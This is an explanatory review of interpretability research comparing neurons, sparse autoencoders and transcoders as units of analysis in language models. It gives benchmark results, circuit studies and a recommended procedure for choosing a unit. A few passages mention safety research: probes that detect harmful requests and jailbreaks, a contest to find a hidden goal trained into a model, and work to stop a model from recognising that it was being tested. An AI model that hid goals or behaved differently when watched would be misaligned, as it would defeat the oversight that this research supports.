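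A feature for Arabic script shows what an analyst can miss by looking only at neurons. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of those on which this feature fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The feature does miss some Arabic text, such as the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text and had little effect on other tokens, apart from some punctuation.

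No single neuron matches the Arabic feature. The feature's direction has coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest by absolute value are negative. The neuron that correlates best with the feature fires on a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The team searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script and found only one passage. Someone who labelled all 512 neurons from their top examples would probably conclude that the model had no feature specific to Arabic.

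These comparisons come from one very small model, and the team chose the Arabic feature because it is easy to test. The comparisons are still strong evidence that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis for that layer. The same may not hold for larger models, and neurons have done much better on some later benchmarks.

### What the features leave out, split and hide

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and making the SAE bigger helps only slowly. Shi and colleagues quote a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The share of the activations' variance that an SAE with n features fails to explain is roughly

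0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

This gives an error of 31% for 16,384 features, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million. The 18.6% floor is extrapolated, so it doesn't prove that some error is unavoidable.

Unexplained variance may not matter if the model doesn't use it. At one site, Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used only two. But in another study, deleting the error, the part that the learned features leave unexplained, from the vectors that run between blocks severely disrupted circuits built from those features. Circuit analysts therefore usually keep the error as an explicit term, which preserves the model's behaviour but leaves part of it unexplained.

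Good reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data with known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The artificial features pointed in random directions, without the correlations and hierarchies of real data, so the recovery rate in a language model could be quite different.

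The number of features an analyst finds depends on the size of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in an SAE with 512 learned features, three in one with 4,096, and many more in one with 16,384. They call this feature splitting and regard larger SAEs as showing the same features at a higher resolution. At first they could find no rule for one of the three base64 features. It turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction they had not thought to look for.

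Splitting can also happen when the data has no finer structure. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, generated data from two clusters. An SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed features achieved a lower loss than the best SAE with two features. A split in a larger SAE is therefore not evidence that the model makes the same distinction. An analyst would have to show that the parts have different effects.

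A subtler fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one does. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. If an SAE has one learned feature for each direction, both fire at strength 1 on the word "short", for a total penalty of 2λ. The SAE could instead point the "short" feature halfway between the two directions and fire only that feature, at strength √2. The reconstruction is just as exact, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature then no longer fires on "short", and looking at its top examples will never show that exception.

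Chanin and colleagues found a case of feature absorption in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words that begin with S did not activate on "short", and a feature for that word carried the spelling information instead. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while removing any other feature had little effect. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35% and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

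Those rates come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand. The Matryoshka SAE, which must be able to reconstruct the activations from its first few features alone as well as from the full set, partly remedies absorption. In a comparison of seven designs, widening the SAE made absorption worse in every design but this one. With any other design, it is risky to treat an inactive feature as evidence that the concept is absent.

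### Random seeds and random models

A model's neurons are fixed, but the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from it vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features had only 30% of them in common. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty had more features in common than those with the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

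The disagreement may matter less than the 30% suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same low-dimensional space in each run, but the SAEs divided it up differently. It's worth checking that a second run also finds a feature before building an argument on that feature alone.

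A more basic worry is that the usual scores may reflect little of what the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs can score well even on a transformer that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control, shuffling the weights of their own model. When they inspected the resulting features by hand, they could tell them apart from the trained model's features, because many fired on a single token and the rest made little sense.

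*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained model and handicapped the SAE instead, by freezing part of it at its random starting values or letting its directions move only slightly. Shi and colleagues give these scores:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated labels predict when a feature fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One feature detects a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
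| Editing features changes the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features. Tests with a known answer better distinguish trained models from untrained ones. SAE features reconstructed the board state with a score of 0.85 on a transformer trained to predict chess moves, and 0.01 on an untrained transformer. This suggests that SAEs do find something the model learned in training, although simple linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98.

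### Simple probes and DeepMind's change of view

Ordinary probes have also done well against learned features in language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared methods of detecting a concept under four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Probes built on learned features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in all four. Adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they found a strong enough baseline.

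In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported a similarly disappointing result. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. They expected a probe on a few learned features to work best on new jailbreaks, since it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

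A linear probe on all the activations was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A single learned feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which shows that the SAE had lost some of the information.

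Probes have an advantage here because they learn from labelled examples and an SAE does not. These results also don't favour single neurons, since a linear probe weighs every coordinate of a layer and so finds a direction. Still, the results are a good reason to try a probe before training an SAE when labelled examples of a concept are already available.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it, but they did not call SAEs useless. The learned features had helped them spot formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts that a probe could have exploited. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also catch such flaws.

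By the end of the year the team had a clearer idea of when SAEs help. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, calls them a powerful tool for "unsupervised discovery", but recommends building a dataset when there is something specific to study. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day, Nanda said that SAEs are "pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but do worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a known concept.

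His favourite successes fit this division. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a contest in which teams of researchers had to discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. A team with access to an SAE won easily. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a simpler tool would have failed. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested, it already knew which concept to target. The best method was to subtract the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

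At the start of 2026, the team reserved SAEs for generating hypotheses and otherwise started with the simplest method that might work. It had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of working on specific safety problems, and it saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough for frontier use. The wider field has not settled on one goal. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as two of six research orientations.

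## When to keep neurons as the unit of analysis

Bricken and colleagues showed that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis for a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Between October 2025 and October 2026, three groups compared neurons with learned features in much larger models, and the neurons did far better.

### Neurons on a benchmark for learned features

SAEBench is a collection of tests for comparing SAEs. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran it on the neurons of five language models, treating each neuron as if it were a learned feature. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten strongest neurons on each token, and the neurons of a transformer with random weights. For some models they included a transcoder, which is a wide, sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its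 input. These are some of the scores for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| | Sparse probing | Automated labels | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.025 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.000 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.000 |
| Neurons of a random transformer | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.007 |

In sparse probing, the neurons come within 0.02 of the SAE. But a random transformer, which has learned nothing, comes within 0.05, so we can't learn much about either from this test. The random transformer also scores low on absorption, where lower is better, which is a reason to be similarly cautious about the neurons' perfect score.

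Neurons' labelling scores are only 30% of the way from the random transformer's score to the SAE's, while the score for the ten strongest neurons is 90% of the way. This suggests that neurons are hard to label because of their weak activations.

One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing which kind he was looking at. He found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. So neurons matched SAE features here partly because most of the SAE features were hard to interpret too. This was one person's judgement of one layer, and only one SAE size was tested per model.

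### Smaller circuits from the right coordinates

Some of the best evidence against neurons had come from circuits. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the faithfulness of a circuit C as

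(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the intact model's preference for the correct verb, m(C) is its preference when every unit outside the circuit is frozen at its average, and m(∅) is its preference when every unit is frozen. If these values were 5, 4 and 1, the faithfulness would be (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. Fewer than 100 learned features accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

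However, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector inside the model, including the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. The layer computes that output, y, by multiplying its neurons' activations, h, by a matrix called the down-projection:

y = Wh

Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and an output with 4,096 coordinates. Each neuron adds a multiple of one column of the output weight matrix, and that column generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 places. If a single neuron detects plural subjects, a circuit made of neurons needs only one unit to include it, while a circuit made of output coordinates may need hundreds, each of which also carries contributions from the layer's other neurons.

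In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of activations with circuits made of output coordinates on the same agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. The activation circuits were about 100 times smaller, which they attribute to activations having a privileged basis that outputs lack.

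This removed most of the advantage of SAE features. The rest came from how researchers choose which units to include. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so they estimate each neuron's effect instead. They multiply the change in its activation between two sentences by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activation. In a nonlinear model, that rate may not hold for larger changes. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several intermediate points but can be noisy in deep models.

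Arora and colleagues replaced it with relevance patching, which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues had described in *RelP* (2025). RelP treats three nonlinear parts of the model as constants, fixed at their values on the current sentence: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of the activation function. The model is then linear except for a multiplication in each MLP layer, where a Llama neuron's activation is the product of two terms that both depend on the input.

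RelP halves the gradient through that product. If the two terms are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each term by its gradient credits 3 × 2 = 6 to the first and 2 × 3 = 6 to the second, a total of 12. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 6. Without this correction, the credit along a path would double at every MLP layer it passed through.

With RelP, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Freezing just those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and SAE features no longer gave smaller circuits than neurons did. This is strong evidence that earlier work underestimated neurons, although subject-verb agreement in short template sentences is a simple behaviour.

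### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then tried a task with an intermediate step. They asked the chat version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin.

They first excluded 12 neurons that were active on everything. RelP then selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with relevant automated labels and sorted them by hand into six groups:

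| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

Researchers at Anthropic had already found these groups in a different model, using learned features. To test them, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, which is called steering. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

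Steering a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

The six groups make the circuit look tidier than it is. They leave out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose the other 23 because their labels made sense. Steering the "state" group failed, so only the labels support its supposed role, and even some of the labels fit loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

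### A causal neuron can have several meanings

Even when a small circuit of neurons accounts for most of a network's performance on a task, each neuron in it may have more than one meaning. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, for example, could be an essential part of a small circuit for recognising cars, and a researcher who traced that circuit using only pictures of streets would never see the neuron respond to a cat.

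The agreement circuits contain likely examples of polysemantic neurons. Neuron 725 in layer 19 has an automated label about chemical production for its positive activations and another about French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va" for its negative ones. The French verbs may be related to agreement, but the chemistry probably isn't.

Whether a neuron's other responses matter depends on how the circuit will be used. Someone who wants to change the model's answers to questions about state capitals can steer neuron 8079 without knowing everything else it responds to. But using the same neuron to detect whenever the model is representing capitals requires knowing how it behaves on other text.

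### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons make good circuits, what do learned features add? In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

They count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. When a neuron in these models is strongly active, its activation is roughly

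a ≈ (w₁ · x)(w₂ · x)

where x is the layer's input, w₁ and w₂ are two sets of weights, and the first factor is usually positive. If the two factors are about equal, increasing the activation most quickly means moving x in the direction w₂ + w₁. If the second factor is equally large but negative, the direction is w₂ − w₁. These two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a neuron can respond to unrelated things with opposite signs.

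A transcoder feature also has an input direction, which determines when it fires, and an output direction, which it adds to the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski call it a neuron feature if both directions closely match those of the same neuron. Their usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of the active features in the second half of each model, and more than half for seven of the 13 transcoders. They were a much smaller share of all the features a transcoder had learned, because they fire over ten times as often as other features.

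Ye and colleagues had found much less overlap, with close matches for only 3.2% of a transcoder's features. But they required a similarity of 0.9, looked at a middle layer, and counted every feature equally no matter how often it fired.

Neuron features are also more stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared pairs of training runs, as Paulo and Belrose had done for SAEs, using transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Only about 22,000 of the roughly one million features in a transcoder had a close match in the other run. That is close to the layer's 20,480 units if we count each of its 10,240 neurons twice, but only 10,500 of the stable features were neuron features.

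The result also depends on how the transcoder is trained. These transcoders used the TopK design. With JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold for firing, a transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. The researchers have not explained what the other stable features represent, so it is too early to conclude that copies of neurons are the only features transcoders reliably learn.

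### Matching the model's output

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether a few strong neurons could stand in for the whole MLP layer by keeping only the strongest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. This worked badly at first. In Gemma 3 4B, it produced a larger error in the layer's output than replacing that output with its average.

They then trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output much more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

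The comparison may favour neurons because the linear map was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to reproduce a layer's output. The neurons also needed some training to outperform the transcoders.

In a separate test, the researchers compared how the MLP layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. Neuron features accounted for almost all of the similarity between the two. This is partly expected, because the layer's response is the sum of its neurons' responses, so a feature that copies a neuron is bound to resemble part of it. But a feature that accurately combined several neurons should also have contributed to the similarity, and the other features mostly didn't.

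### What single neurons miss

The same paper has some of the best evidence for keeping transcoders. In one test, a language model was given ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which unit a new passage activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the passages came from the whole range of activations.

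Neurons are particularly bad at isolating two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski found the neuron and the transcoder feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. They then checked whether the passage that most strongly activated each unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons.

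A standard probe would have missed most of this difference. Probes on eight neurons from a single layer separated the phrases from similar text almost perfectly, with scores of 0.98 to 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. The eight neurons together carried the information, but no single neuron was devoted to it. This agrees with what Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found about compound expressions in 2023.

The advantage of transcoders varies a lot, though. In Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder's features passed the phrase test 21.7% of the time, while those of another, trained differently, passed only 2.6% of the time. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B passed 20.1% of the time. That model is a mixture of experts. Its MLP layers contain many small networks, only a few of which run on each token, so it has many more neurons that can specialize.

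Neurons also tend to match learned features less well in early layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used transcoders to trace circuits, neuron features made up at least 38% of the units in the last third of each model they tested, but at most 33% in the first third. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic.

Their most detailed example of polysemanticity comes from a later layer. They asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and looked at layer 22. Three neurons responded to the word:

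- Neuron 5039 also responds to "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responds to many colours and to the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 responds to "red", "ted" and "teddy", which sound alike.

One transcoder had a feature whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons came close to the feature's output direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for neuron 5039 alone. Red is the obvious thing that three of the four neurons have in common, though none of those three means "red" by itself.

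This is how a learned feature should help with a polysemantic neuron. But a second transcoder, from Google's Gemma Scope collection, mostly reproduced the three neurons, including the confusion between "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure whether the model itself uses a separate "red" feature.

### How to choose a unit

None of these results supports using the same unit everywhere. A reasonable procedure is:

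1. **Start from the purpose.** To detect a known concept, collect labelled examples and try a linear probe. The remaining steps are for tracing how a model computes something, or for looking for concepts nobody has specified.

2. **Set up a proper neuron baseline.** Use the activations before the down-projection, treat positive and negative activations as separate units, and keep about the 64 strongest on each token in each layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend this baseline for any comparison with learned features.

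3. **Consider the layer and the model.** In the second half of a model, neurons are a good default. In the first half, it's worth trying a transcoder as well, preferably one with at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which may already have about half as many neurons in a layer as a typical transcoder has features.

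4. **Consider the concept.** A single neuron may be enough for something broad, like the language of a text. For a particular phrase, try learned features or small groups of neurons. In either case, check that the concept appears in the ordinary text that activates the unit most strongly, since a good probe score doesn't guarantee this.

5. **Test the circuit on the original model.** Use RelP to find candidate neurons, then ablate or steer them. If the aim is only to predict or change behaviour on that task, it doesn't matter much whether each neuron has other meanings. Before giving a neuron a name or using it to monitor other text, check its label across the whole range of its activations.

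6. **Compare any learned feature with the neurons.** If it is a neuron feature, use the neuron instead, because it doesn't depend on a training run. If it isn't, look for the same feature in a second run and check that changing it has the expected effect on the model's output.
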